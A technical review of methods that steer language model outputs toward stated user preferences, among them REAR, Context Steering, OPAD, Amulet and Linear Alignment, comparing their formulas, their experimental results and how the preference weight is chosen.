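Users and developers will phrase the same preference differently, so the score would be of little use if small changes in wording had large effects. Zhang and colleagues tested three preference texts on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and pools of 16 responses. Maths problems come without a user's preference, so each text was an instruction about how to work. For comparison, they ran the model without a preference text, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and produces one response.

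| Preference text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed: act as a rigorous mathematician and double-check the result by working backwards or using another method | 82.6% |
| Brief: solve the problem step by step | 81.8% |
| Unrelated: "You are a creative fiction writer" | 74.8% |
| None, with greedy decoding | 74.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a relevant text does not need careful engineering, and that an irrelevant one does not help REAR. The results support the first conclusion, at least for this task, because scores with the detailed and brief texts differ by only four problems out of 500.

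The second conclusion is less secure because the text is part of the full prompt from which the model samples and also determines the score. An instruction to check its work may lead the model to generate 16 better solutions before any scoring takes place, and text telling it that it is a fiction writer may lead it to generate 16 worse ones. The unrelated text may even have made the samples worse, and selection by score may then have compensated by picking the best of them. The test can't rule this out because it doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

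A fixed pool of solutions would separate the two effects. One could sample 16 solutions per problem from a single prompt, score them using each text in turn, and measure how often the solution chosen using each text is correct. The average accuracy of each original pool would also help, since it is the expected accuracy of choosing from that pool at random.

For maths problems, Zhang and colleagues select the candidate with "the most accumulated REAR scores", which could mean that they add up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer. Hugging Face did this with a trained reward model and found that it consistently beat choosing the single solution with the highest score. If REAR's maths results were obtained this way, some of the gain comes from agreement among the samples. A later section covers the comparison with majority voting.

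The test also provides little evidence about preferences like the dislike of games. An instruction to solve a problem step by step suits the problem, so the relevance and preference terms should give high scores to mostly the same solutions. A personal preference matters most when it conflicts with the usual answer, and in those cases the wording could have more influence, for instance if one phrasing led to more replies like C.

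### Searching line by line

Best-of-N finishes all 16 responses, including those that go wrong in the first line. Tree search scores unfinished responses and continues only the better ones. Zhang and colleagues use diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which Hugging Face developed for maths problems. They treat each line as one step, so the model stops at each line break for scoring. With four starting nodes and a width of four, their search proceeds as follows.

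1. Start four separate trees from the full prompt.
2. In each tree, sample four candidates for the next line, which makes 16 in all.
3. Compute the REAR score of each partial response, from its first token to the end of the new line.
4. In each tree, keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the other three.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the four survivors until each tree has a finished response or reaches the length limit.
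6. Return the response with the highest score among the four.

Each round generates 16 lines, so the number of generated tokens is about the same as for 16 complete responses. Similar token counts don't imply similar running times, which a later section gives.

Hugging Face keeps the trees separate to preserve variety. Its earlier experiments used beam search, which pools all the candidates and continues the best ones. When one step scored highly, its descendants crowded out the other candidates. REAR's pseudocode is closer to beam search than the list above is. It starts from a single prompt, pools the continuations of all branches, and keeps several based on score and "diversity", which it doesn't define. The paper's appendix describes four initial nodes and a choice among the branches of each node, which fits Hugging Face's version. Anyone reimplementing the method should probably follow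 that version because it is fully specified.

The second fault Hugging Face found affects programs that use line breaks as boundaries. Llama 3's template trims line breaks from the end of the model's turn, so a program that passes the partial response through the template in every round loses the break it has just generated, and the model's output becomes strange. Appending the saved tokens avoids this problem too.

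How much the search differs from best-of-N depends on how many line breaks the responses contain. If the responses have none, each tree picks the best of four complete responses and the last step picks the best of the four trees' picks, which is the same as best-of-16. If the response is a list of ten suggestions, the search can intervene ten times.

Those extra chances let tree search reach much rarer responses. Best-of-16 can return a particular response at most 16 times as often as ordinary sampling would. Tree search can multiply the frequency by up to four at each line, so for a ten-line response with four trees, the limit is 4¹¹, or about four million. Real searches will stay far below that, but the candidate pool offers less protection than it does in best-of-16. If the model has a 5% chance of restating the user's dislike in any given line, at least one of four candidates will do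 so about 19% of the time, and a large λ would probably select that candidate.

### The missing term in unfinished responses

Scoring a partial response also strains the theory behind the score. For a finished response, the unknown terms Z in the reward cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every candidate. For an unfinished response of k tokens, they add up to

Z(s₀) − γᵏZ(s_k)

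where s₀ is the question and s_k is the question followed by those k tokens. The second term differs between candidates because their tokens differ, and with γ at 1 it doesn't fade as the response gets longer. Rearranging the definition of Z gives

Z(s_k) = V(s_k) + λ × [V(s_k, p) − V(s_k)]

The log-probabilities don't give the state values V, and λ multiplies the bracket, so the missing term can become large when λ is 20. This may be one reason tree search did best with a much smaller weight on some tasks.

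Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the value terms cancel only over a whole trajectory. They still use the same formula for complete and partial responses, and they list the ability to score partial ones as one of REAR's advantages over ordinary reward models. For partial responses, dropping −γᵏZ(s_k) is an approximation, and they don't estimate the error.

Knowing Z(s_k) would correct the reward earned so far, but that would not be enough to guide the search. The search should pick the partial response that will lead to the best finished one, so it should rank candidates by their score so far plus what the remaining tokens will add. REAR's tree search uses only the score so far, which amounts to assuming that the remaining tokens will add equally to every candidate's score.

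In another invented example, two candidates compete for the first line. "Here are some ideas" has a preference term of 0, and "Here are some ideas that don't involve games" has +3. At a large λ, the search keeps the second and discards the first. Because the second line already rules out games, the lines after it are about as probable without the preference text in the prompt as with it, and they add only 1, for a total of 4. The first candidate would have gone on to recommend study groups and projects, each more probable with the preference text than without it, and would have finished with a total of 5.

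In Hugging Face's original experiments, the scores came from a process reward model, a separate model that estimates the probability that a step will eventually lead to the correct answer. REAR does not require training or running a second model, but it has no replacement for this estimate.

The relevance term's bias toward short text adds to the problem when lines differ in length. At −0.5 per token, a six-token heading scores 17 points higher than a 40-token sentence, even though the full responses that begin with them may be equally long. At λ = 20, a difference of 0.85 in the preference term offsets this lead, but at λ = 1 the lead could easily determine which line is kept.

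If all four responses have ended, the missing term does not affect the choice in step 6, so the approximation affects only which four responses reach that step. A response that reaches the 2,048-token limit has not ended, and its score contains the same error, in best-of-N as well. A practitioner can measure the effect of the approximation on a small set of questions by completing the response several times from each candidate line and checking how often the line with the highest partial score also leads to the highest average final score. If it rarely does, best-of-N is the safer choice.

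## Reweighting every token instead of whole responses

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among responses that the unmodified model generates. The alternative is to apply the contrast during generation. At each step, a program computes the next-token probabilities under both prompts, amplifies the difference between them and samples the next token from the result. This produces a single response, with no ranking step.

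For a candidate token a, after the tokens y_<t generated so far, the rule is

new probability of a ∝ π(a | q, y_<t) × [π(a | q, p, y_<t) / π(a | q, y_<t)]^λ

The sign ∝ means that the program divides the right-hand side by its total over the vocabulary so that the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of the right-hand side is the relevance term for one token plus λ times the preference term for that token. As before, λ = 1 leaves the full prompt's probabilities unchanged.

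1. Run the model on the question-only prompt followed by the response so far.
2. Run it on the full prompt followed by the same tokens.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, add (1 − λ) times the first log-probability to λ times the second.
4. Convert the results to probabilities, sample one token and append it to both texts.
5. Repeat until the model generates the end-of-turn token.

Suppose "study", as the start of "study group", has a probability of 0.1% under the question-only prompt and 1% under the full prompt. At λ = 3, the rule raises it to about 51%, if the preference text changes the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor. Best-of-16 would usually have no response with this token to choose from.

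Steps 1 and 2 require two runs of the model for each token, and neither can start until the previous token is known, so the second run adds more time than REAR's second pass over a finished response. He et al. note that token-level steering could also work with commercial models that return log-probabilities. Few services would make this practical, because step 3 needs the log-probability of every possible next token and the caller would have to send two requests per token.

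### Context Steering

He and colleagues write the rule for Context Steering as

steered output = output(full) + λ_CS × [output(full) − output(question-only)]

Collecting terms gives the full prompt's output a weight of 1 + λ_CS, which is why λ_CS is REAR's λ minus one.

The outputs in this formula are logits, but log-probabilities give the same result. At each step, the two differ by an amount that is the same for every token, and this amount disappears in the conversion to probabilities. Many samplers set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. If a program does this to the question-only output before combining the outputs, some differences become infinite.

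The paper uses λ in two ways. Its formula for several contexts starts from the question-only output, so with a single context its λ equals REAR's. The same is true of its formula for the probability of a whole text. It therefore helps to check which formula a weight belongs to before copying it.

He and colleagues demonstrate the effect by asking Llama-2-7B-chat to explain Newton's second law to a user who says "I am a toddler". At λ_CS = −1, which removes the context, the model gives the textbook formula. At 0 it talks about pushing a toy car, and at 3 it opens with "WOWZA!" and describes running around and playing.

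In their main test of this effect, 15 people each rated 70 film descriptions for how well they fitted a stated taste in films. The weights ran from −1 to 3, or 0 to 4 on REAR's scale, and the raters didn't know which weight had produced each description. Ratings rose with the weight (rank correlation 0.67), but the raters judged only personalisation, not accuracy or usefulness. For a user who likes comedies and asks about *Blade Runner 2049*, the most strongly steered description dwells on humorous exchanges between the film's androids, although a less steered one describes the film as primarily serious.

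He et al. also apply the rule in reverse, finding the λ_CS that makes a finished text most probable. This exposed a weakness in comparing a statement with no statement at all. "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes every mention of STEM more probable, because it also indicates that the conversation is about STEM. To fix this, they compare the statement with its opposite, "I am of high STEM proficiency".

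The same remedy could apply to "I dislike learning through games". If the other prompt contained "I like learning through games", the topic of games would raise both probabilities, so its effect would largely cancel. The score would still favour a response that restates the dislike, because such a response is also improbable after the opposite statement. The relevance term would also become the response's likelihood for somebody who enjoys games, which is a poor measure of general relevance. He and colleagues suggest using the pair of opposite statements to measure λ_CS, not to generate text.

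### OPAD

*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar rule, derived from a different starting point. Its method, OPAD, uses a written principle as the preference text, such as an instruction to behave like an experienced researcher.

Ideally, the model's responses under the principle would follow the same distribution as the responses people prefer. That distribution isn't available at inference, so Zhu and colleagues instead move the model's output under the principle away from its output without it. They argue that this works when the output without the principle matches people's preferences poorly, the principle describes the preferred responses well, and the model can generate a wider range of responses without the principle than with it. But garbled text is also far from the output without the principle, so the method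 relies heavily on its other component, a KL penalty for moving away from the output under the full prompt.

The reward for a token is the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without the principle, plus the same log-ratio for the token before it:

r_t = log [π(y_t | q, p, y_<t) / π(y_t | q, y_<t)] + the same quantity for y_(t−1)

Maximising the average reward minus β times the KL penalty gives a solution of the same form as in reinforcement learning:

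new probability of y_t ∝ π(y_t | q, p, y_<t) × exp(r_t / β)

Zhu and colleagues include the previous token's log-ratio to capture dependence between successive steps, but it has no effect in the equations as written. The previous token is already fixed when the program chooses the next one, so its log-ratio multiplies every candidate's probability by the same factor, and the normalisation removes it. This leaves the general rule with λ = 1 + 1/β. They set β = 2 for personal preferences, which gives λ = 1.5, and β = 1 for general helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, which gives λ = 2.

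On a dataset of preferences from four professional domains, a model judge preferred Vicuna-7B's response with OPAD to its response with ordinary prompting that included the principle in 56% of cases. It preferred the ordinary response in 7.5%, and the rest were ties. The advantage was smaller for the larger Vicuna-33B, at 39.5% to 12.5%. The results also depended heavily on the weight. On the same dataset, OPAD lost 7% of comparisons at a weight of 1.5, 19% at 2 and 49% at 3, where it lost more often than it won.

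Much of OPAD's benefit probably comes from contrasting the two prompts, whichever formula is used. Self-contrastive decoding, one of the baselines, also contrasts them, but as Zhu and colleagues write it, this method adds a multiple of the difference between the two *probabilities*, with no logarithm. A token that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore gains less than one that rises from 0.50 to 0.55, whereas OPAD would favour the first token much more because its probability has risen tenfold. Yet OPAD's win and loss rates against this baseline were within five percentage points of each other for five of the seven models tested on the professional preferences.

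### Amulet

Amulet treats choosing each token as an online learning problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly revises a decision as information arrives. Zhang, Bai and colleagues start from π₁, the next-token probabilities under the full prompt, and revise them over many rounds before sampling the token. In round t, the algorithm does two things.

1. It computes a utility for each token, u_t(a) = α × [log π_t(a) − log π(a | q, y_<t)], which is high if the current probability exceeds the question-only probability.
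2. It finds the probabilities that maximise the sum of all the utilities so far, minus a penalty of strength κ for leaving π₁ and a penalty of strength 1/η for leaving π_t. (The paper writes λ for κ.)

The second step has an exact solution:

log π_(t+1)(a) = [η × (u₁ + … + u_t) + κηt × log π₁(a) + log π_t(a)] / (κηt + 1) + a constant

No new information arrives between rounds, since everything on the right-hand side comes from the same two sets of log-probabilities. Each π_t is therefore an instance of the general rule with some weight w_t in place of λ, starting from w₁ = 1. Substituting this into the solution gives

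w_(t+1) = [αη × (w₁ + … + w_t) + κηt + w_t] / (κηt + 1)

This formula doesn't contain the token, the question or the preference, so a given number of rounds always produces the same weight. With the paper's settings (η = 10, α = κ = 2), the weights are as follows.

| Probabilities used | π₁ | π₂₀ | π₄₀ | π₆₀ | π₈₀ | π₁₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent λ | 1 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

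Running Amulet for 60 iterations, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared it with REAR, is thus equivalent to applying the general rule once with λ at about 5.6. A practitioner could replace the loop with one line of code. (A later section gives the running times.)

The calculation also explains why most Amulet runs scored best with between 40 and 80 iterations and did worse with more. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting a utility that only approximates the user's real preference. The best iteration counts correspond to λ values between about 5.2 and 5.9. At these settings, λ grows without limit as iterations increase, although ever more slowly, so choosing the number of iterations indirectly sets λ.

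Amulet's main experiment covered 64 combinations of four models, four question sets and four style preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). A reward model scored the responses. Amulet had the highest average score in 75% of the combinations, Linear Alignment in 20%, and stating the preference in an ordinary prompt in 2%. These results support using a weight well above 1. They aren't evidence for online learning itself, because the simple rule with the same weight would produce the same probabilities, and the experiment didn't include Context Steering.

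### Linear Alignment

Gao and colleagues' Linear Alignment makes a single update at each token. Zhu and colleagues reproduce its formula:

μ* = μ_β + [φ(μ_β) / (δ − log Z(μ_β))]^(1/p) × [∇Q / ‖∇Q‖]^(1/(p−1))

Here μ_β is the model's original output and μ* is the new one. Q is the value of an output for this user, and its gradient ∇Q is the direction in which Q rises fastest. The method treats Q as linear near the original output. The best output within the permitted distance is then the one farthest along the gradient, so the method can find it without iteration. The first bracket sets how far the output moves. Because Q is unknown, the method estimates the gradient as the difference between the outputs with and without the preference text.

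In the simplest case, p = 2, the update adds a step of length c in the direction of that difference, d. Dividing d by its own length ‖d‖ keeps only its direction. If the original output is the one under the full prompt, the equivalent preference weight is

λ = 1 + c / ‖d‖

Under this formula, Linear Alignment's λ changes from token to token. If the step length were 2, for example, λ would be 1.5 where the preference text has changed the output by 4, and 5 where it has changed the output by only 0.5. The weight is therefore largest at the tokens where the preference text changes the output least. Some of those small differences will be noise, which the division amplifies.

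Zhu and colleagues also argue that a straight line is a good approximation only close to its starting point, so a preference text that changes the output a great deal should give a poor estimate of the gradient. They give this as one reason why OPAD's lead over Linear Alignment was larger on personal preferences than on general helpfulness and harmlessness. With Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 19.5% on personal preferences, while it won 36% and lost 33% on general helpfulness and harmlessness.

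Linear Alignment still improved on prompting. In Amulet's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and the "creative" preference, the average reward-model score was 0.34 with ordinary prompting, 0.43 with Linear Alignment and 0.56 with Amulet. Part of Amulet's lead over Linear Alignment may come from a difference in steering strength, since the experiment didn't match the two methods' weights.

| Method | Setting | Equivalent λ |
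|---|---|---|
| Context Steering | λ_CS | λ_CS + 1, fixed |
| OPAD | β = 2 or β = 1 | 1.5 or 2, fixed |
| Amulet | 60 iterations, η = 10, α = κ = 2 | about 5.6, fixed |
| Linear Alignment | step length c | changes at every token |

### Why token-level and response-level reweighting differ

The general rule uses the same two terms as the REAR score, but applying it at every token doesn't generate responses in proportion to their scores. A made-up example with two-token responses shows why.

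The first token is *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5, whether or not the prompt contains the preference. After *a*, a "good" second token has probability 0.1 without the preference text and 0.2 with it. After *b*, the good token has probability 0.5 in both cases. In this example, λ is 3.

Token-level reweighting doesn't change the first token's probabilities, because the preference text has no effect on them. If the first token is *a*, the good second token gets a weight of 0.1 × (0.2/0.1)³ = 0.8, and the other token gets 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)³ = 0.63. Dividing both by their sum, 1.43, gives the good token a probability of 0.56. After *b*, both weights are 0.5, and the probabilities don't change.

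Response-level reweighting multiplies the weights along the whole response and normalises once, at the end. The two responses that begin with *a* have a combined weight of 0.5 × 1.43 = 0.72, and the two that begin with *b* have 0.5. The probability of *a* is then 0.72/1.22, or 0.59.

The two results differ only because of the factor of 1.43. The token-level program divides it out at the second token, after choosing the first. The response-level calculation keeps it, and so accounts for what *a* makes possible later. Calculating the factor exactly would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation, which is infeasible for real text. REAR's tree search also lacks this factor when it scores unfinished responses.

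Best-of-N follows neither distribution, because it always returns the highest-scoring response in its pool.

| Response | Full prompt, no reweighting | Token-level, λ = 3 | Response-level, λ = 3 | Best-of-16, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, good | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| *a*, other | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| *b*, good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | under 0.001 |
| *b*, other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | under 0.001 |
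| Any response with *a* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | over 0.999 |

"*a*, good" has the highest score, and 81% of pools of 16 contain it. Nearly all the remaining pools contain "*a*, other", which has the next highest score. To approximate the response-level distribution, a program could instead pick one of the N candidates at random, with weights proportional to exp((λ − 1) × preference term). At λ = 20, these weights would be so unequal that the program would usually pick the candidate with the largest preference term.

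Looking ahead achieves very little in this case. The total probability of a good second token is 0.53 under both token-level and response-level reweighting. At λ = 2, looking ahead would lower it slightly, from 0.430 to 0.426. The preference term measures how much the preference text changes a probability, and after *b* the text changes nothing, even though *b* leads to a good token half the time. For any λ above 1, response-level reweighting favours first tokens after which the preference text makes a difference, whether or not they are the best way to satisfy the preference.

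### Large weights and garbled text

REAR's usual weight of 20 would make the text incoherent if applied to each token. He et al. recommend keeping λ_CS between −4 and 4, which is −3 to 5 on REAR's scale, though the safe range varies by case. At λ_CS = 6, or 7 on REAR's scale, one of their examples begins "as Mechaniast engineer yourselfoot ray happy".

They describe this as a numerical problem, but exact arithmetic would also produce it. A token that makes no sense in its context might have a probability of one in a million under the question-only prompt and one in 100,000 under the full prompt. The rule gives it a weight of 10^(λ−6) before normalisation, while a sensible token with probability 0.5 under both prompts has a weight of 0.5 whatever the value of λ. The nonsensical token's weight is 0.1 at λ = 5, 1 at λ = 6 and 10¹⁴ at λ = 20. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens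 or more, so a few are likely to have a large ratio between their full-prompt and question-only probabilities by chance.

The REAR score would reward such a token too, but the unmodified model would choose it only once in 100,000 steps, so it rarely reaches the candidate pool. Under token-level steering, a bad token also becomes part of the text that both runs use to predict the next token. The model is then computing probabilities for text unlike what it normally generates, where the difference between the prompts is a less reliable guide.

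A simple safeguard is to steer only among plausible tokens, for example those at least a tenth as probable as the most probable token under the full prompt. This excludes the nonsensical token at any λ. It also limits what steering can achieve, since it would exclude "study" at 1% if another token had 50%.

Sparse junction steering, a method from 2026, instead steers only at tokens where the model is highly uncertain, with the aim of doing less damage to fluency. This is plausible because many tokens complete a word or follow from grammar, so the model is nearly certain of them and steering has little to add. Choices of content, such as whether to recommend an app or a study group, tend to come at tokens where several continuations are reasonable. The method should work less well when the model is confident and wrong. If the model gives "app" a probability of 97% under the full prompt, the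 method would not steer the token that most needs to change. Where it does steer, it could still favor nonsensical tokens, so a limit on plausibility would still be useful.

### Earlier methods that contrast two models

Subtracting one set of log-probabilities from another predates these methods. In *REAR*, Zhang and colleagues compare their score with three others that use a log-ratio: DExperts (2021), Contrastive Decoding (2023) and Drift (2025). DExperts steers with an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model trained for the purpose. Contrastive Decoding compares a stronger model with a weaker one to remove what He and colleagues call the weaker model's "amateur tendencies". Drift adjusts the output to a user's implicit preferences, and needs hand-designed attributes and examples of which responses the user preferred.

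Zhang and colleagues identify three differences between REAR and the older methods. The older methods change the probability of each next token, whereas REAR scores complete or partial responses. REAR therefore works with best-of-N and tree search, which they say the older methods could not use "without re-design". REAR also requires only a preference text, with no second model, attributes or preference data.

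The two-token case shows that the difference in role is real, and this difference explains why REAR can use much larger weights. The claim about redesign is harder to accept. Summing a log-ratio over a finished response takes one line of code, and the total could rank candidates whether the two sets of probabilities came from two prompts or two models. Conversely, applying REAR's formula to each next token gives Context Steering. Zhang and colleagues have a better argument, which is that the value terms cancel only over a complete response, so the derivation doesn't justify using the formula token by token.

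The third difference, that REAR needs only a written preference and one model, separates it from DExperts, Contrastive Decoding and Drift, but not from the methods most similar to it. Context Steering and OPAD also need only these, but the comparison omits both. Amulet and Linear Alignment share this property too, and the paper uses them as baselines elsewhere.

Token-level steering and response-level scoring can be combined. A program could sample 16 responses with token-level steering at a modest weight, such as 1.5 or 2, and then rank them by the REAR score, using the unmodified model's log-probabilities. The steering would produce more suitable responses to choose from, and the ranking would choose among them without moving the text further from what the model normally generates. Zhang and colleagues test the two approaches only against each other.

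## Setting the weight on the preference

At λ = 20, as in the three-candidate example, one unit of preference term offsets twenty units of relevance, so the preference term largely decides the ranking. Dividing the REAR score by λ leaves the ranking unchanged and makes it easier to compare weights:

S(y) / λ = preference term + relevance term / λ

Relevance has a third of the weight of preference when λ is 3, 5% when λ is 20 and 2% when λ is 50. Raising λ from 20 to 50 should therefore change relatively few choices.

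Relevance has more influence when the candidates differ widely in it. If one response has a relevance term 100 lower than another because it is 200 tokens longer, its preference term must be 5 higher to make up the difference at λ = 20. Between two answers of similar length, the gap in relevance might be 10, which a preference term half a unit higher would offset. The same λ can therefore balance the two terms differently for essays than for one-line answers. Much of the variation in the relevance term comes from length and wording. A large λ suppresses this variation along with genuine differences in relevance, which may be part of why such a large weight works.

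### What the sweeps found

Zhang and colleagues tried four preference weights with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three PrefEval tasks, using greedy decoding as the baseline. In the explicit task, the user states the preference. In the implicit-preference task, the model has to infer it from conversation. In the implicit-choice task, the model picks one of four options.

| Task | Method | Greedy | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
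|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference | best-of-16 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| Explicit preference | tree search | 67.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Implicit choice | best-of-16 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Implicit choice | tree search | 71.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Implicit preference | best-of-16 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Implicit preference | tree search | 12.0 | 14.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
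| Multifaceted Bench | best-of-16 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| Multifaceted Bench | tree search | 75.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 |

A weight of 20 scores highest in six of the eight rows. Zhang and colleagues say that the variation across weights is small compared with REAR's lead over the baselines. That is a fair description of best-of-16 on explicit preferences, where every weight beats greedy decoding by at least 4.4 points and scores vary by 2.7 points across weights. The claim is wrong for Multifaceted Bench, where tree search gains 1.5 points at its best weight but varies by 2.3 points across the four weights and does worse than greedy decoding at λ = 3.

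The weight hardly affected accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy stayed between 82.2% and 82.6% on MATH500, between 16% and 17% on AIME25, and between 65% and 65.8% on AMC23. One would expect this if the two terms mostly favour the same solutions.

None of these sweeps includes the proper baseline, λ = 1, so they can't separate the effect of reweighting from the effect of selection.

### What a larger weight costs

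PrefEval's model judge grades several aspects of each response, so Zhang and colleagues could examine helpfulness and preference-following separately on the explicit task. Raising λ increased the preference score and reduced helpfulness for both best-of-N and tree search. The overall score first improved and then declined because it combines the two.

Part of this result is arithmetic, because as the preference weight rises, each new winner in a fixed pool has a higher preference term and a lower relevance term. The experiment also showed that the judge's grades moved in the same directions as the terms.

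The preference score, however, averages two grades, one for not violating the preference and one for *acknowledging* it. A reply that restates the user's dislike of games has a large preference term and would also score well on acknowledgement, whatever it went on to recommend. Some of the rise in the preference score could therefore come from responses that mention the preference more but don't follow it any better. Zhang and colleagues plot only the average, so the size of this effect is unknown.

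The best λ therefore depends on how the benchmark combines its grades. A developer who gives helpfulness more weight than it has in PrefEval's overall score would choose a smaller λ based on the same responses.

Amplifying a context can also make answers less accurate, and Context Steering (He et al.) gives a rough measure of this effect. The paper tested Llama-2-7B on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while amplifying contexts irrelevant to the answer, such as "I am a middle school teacher". Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at a weight equivalent to λ = 4 in REAR. False contexts, such as "Math is not real", lowered accuracy no more than irrelevant ones. The loss is modest, but it brings no benefit, since none of these contexts could have improved an answer.

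### Whether 20 is a safe default

Zhang and colleagues call a weight of 20 a robust default, but their main results table does not always use it. They used 3 for tree search on explicit preferences and 50 for best-of-N on implicit preferences. The main best-of-N score on Ping-Pong, a role-playing benchmark, matches the sweep's result at 50 (3.07), not the one at 20 (3.02). In every case the main table uses the weight that did best in the sweep.

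Choosing a weight on the data used to report results inflates those results, so for each of the eight combinations in the table above, they also picked the best of the four weights on 20% of the data and scored it on the rest. The weight they picked matched the main table's in seven of the eight cases. The exception was best-of-N on implicit preferences, where they picked 20 instead of 50 and the score was 16.9 instead of 17.1.

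This is good evidence that REAR's gains did not come from tuning on the test data, but weaker evidence for 20 as a default. The 20% came from the data that had already favoured the main table's weights, so some agreement was likely. All eight cases also use one model, and the grid jumps from 3 to 10 to 20, with no values below 3.

The test on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is more useful here. Zhang and colleagues kept λ at 20 without tuning it, and on explicit preferences the score rose from 74.6 with greedy decoding to 78.4 with best-of-N and 86.4 with tree search. REAR also beat greedy decoding on the other two benchmarks, though by only about one point on Multifaceted Bench. So 20 can work on a model it wasn't tuned for. They ran no sweep on Llama, so we don't know whether 5 would have worked better.

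A preference weight of 20 seems a reasonable starting point for best-of-N on tasks like these, but "safe" is too strong a word for it, because helpfulness was already falling on the one task where it was measured separately.

### Why tree search may need less weight

With tree search, performance for explicit preferences was best at the smallest weight tested and declined as the weight increased. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a search that selects at every step is more sensitive to an exaggerated preference reward than a method that rates only finished responses.

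With the same λ, tree search can raise the preference term more than twice as much as picking the best of several complete responses. Suppose that responses have ten lines, that the preference term of each line varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that λ is so large that only the preference term matters. The best of 16 complete responses will then have a preference term about 5.6 above the average. A tree search that keeps the best of four candidates for each line gains about 1 per line, or about 10 in all, and picking the best of four finished trees raises the gain to about 12.6. Tree search also has to judge unfinished responses, where λ multiplies part of the error from the missing value term.

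The evidence for a smaller weight is mixed. On implicit choice, tree search scored lowest at λ = 3 and almost five points higher at λ = 20. The clearest apparent support comes from Ping-Pong, where tree search peaked at λ = 1 and best-of-N was still improving at 50. However, the two methods were tested over ranges that don't overlap, with tree search at 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and best-of-N at 3 to 50. There is no published score for tree search at 20 on this task.

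On Ping-Pong, the score rose from 2.97 with greedy decoding to 3.03 with tree search at λ = 1. Nothing is reweighted at λ = 1, so the gain comes from the search. Raising λ to 1.5 lowered the score to 2.97 again. On this task, reweighting did not improve on tree search alone at the weights tested.

### A procedure for choosing λ

He et al. correctly say that the right weight depends on the situation and the task, but practitioners still have to find it. For best-of-N, they can do so with a single set of samples.

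1. Collect questions and preferences like those the system will face, and divide them into a tuning set and a test set.
2. For each tuning question, sample a pool of responses from the full prompt and save both terms for every response.
3. Find the winner in each pool at λ = 1 and at a range of larger weights, such as 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Add the response with the largest preference term, which is the limit as λ grows.
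4. Grade every winner for helpfulness and for following the preference, as two separate scores. The helpfulness grader should see only the question, and the preference grader should give no credit for merely mentioning the preference.
5. Starting from λ = 1, raise the weight for as long as the preference score improves and helpfulness holds. Stop at the last value before helpfulness drops by more than the application can afford.
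6. Compare that weight with λ = 1 on the test set. If it isn't better, use λ = 1.

Grading takes most of the effort, and with pools of 16 there are at most 16 responses per question to grade, however many weights one tries. Tree search takes more work to tune because the weight λ affects which lines the model continues from, so each value needs a new run. It makes sense to start with a low value.

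Tuning the weight on a small set of prompts gives unstable results. In *CLIPer*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) steer each token with a small trained classifier instead of a second prompt. The classifier's weight, α, plays much the same role as λ. They tried five values of α, from 0.05 to 0.8, on two random sets of 100 prompts. The best value was 0.5 on one set and 0.8 on the other. This disagreement is unsurprising, because with 100 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. They chose 0.8 after averaging the results from the two sets, but it was also the highest value they tried, so the best weight may be higher.

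Comparing weights on the same pools reduces the noise, since many questions will have the same winner at both weights. If the results for two weights are still too close to tell apart, the smaller weight is better because it changes the model's ordinary behaviour less.

### Several preferences at once

REAR has one λ and one preference text, so a user who dislikes games and also wants short answers must put both into the same text and accept the same weight for both. He and colleagues extend Context Steering to several contexts by giving each its own difference and its own weight. For a whole response and two preferences, p₁ and p₂, their formula becomes

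S(y) = log π(y | q) + λ₁ × [log π(y | q, p₁) − log π(y | q)] + λ₂ × [log π(y | q, p₂) − log π(y | q)]

Every additional preference requires one more pass over the response, and the order of the preferences makes no difference.

He and colleagues expect that setting both weights to 1 will give a result similar to stating both preferences in one prompt. By Bayes' rule, the two methods would give the same ranking if the preferences were independent given the question and the response. Su and colleagues explicitly assume this independence for their classifier, treating the probability that a text fits a set of preferences as the product of the probabilities that it fits each one. This lets them train for each preference alone instead of for every combination, but real preferences often violate the assumption.

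When preferences overlap, weighting them separately counts their shared effect twice. For example, "I dislike learning through games" and "I don't want apps that award badges" would affect the model in much the same way. If their effects were identical, setting λ to 2 for each would be equivalent to setting it to 4 for one. By contrast, a single prompt containing both sentences would have little more effect than a prompt containing only one.

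Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. He and colleagues asked a model for a place to visit in Tokyo, with the contexts "I am hungry" and "I am feeling adventurous". With both weights at 1, the model listed restaurants that weren't especially adventurous. The hunger context evidently changed the model's probabilities more. With both weights at 2, the model suggested adventurous places to eat.

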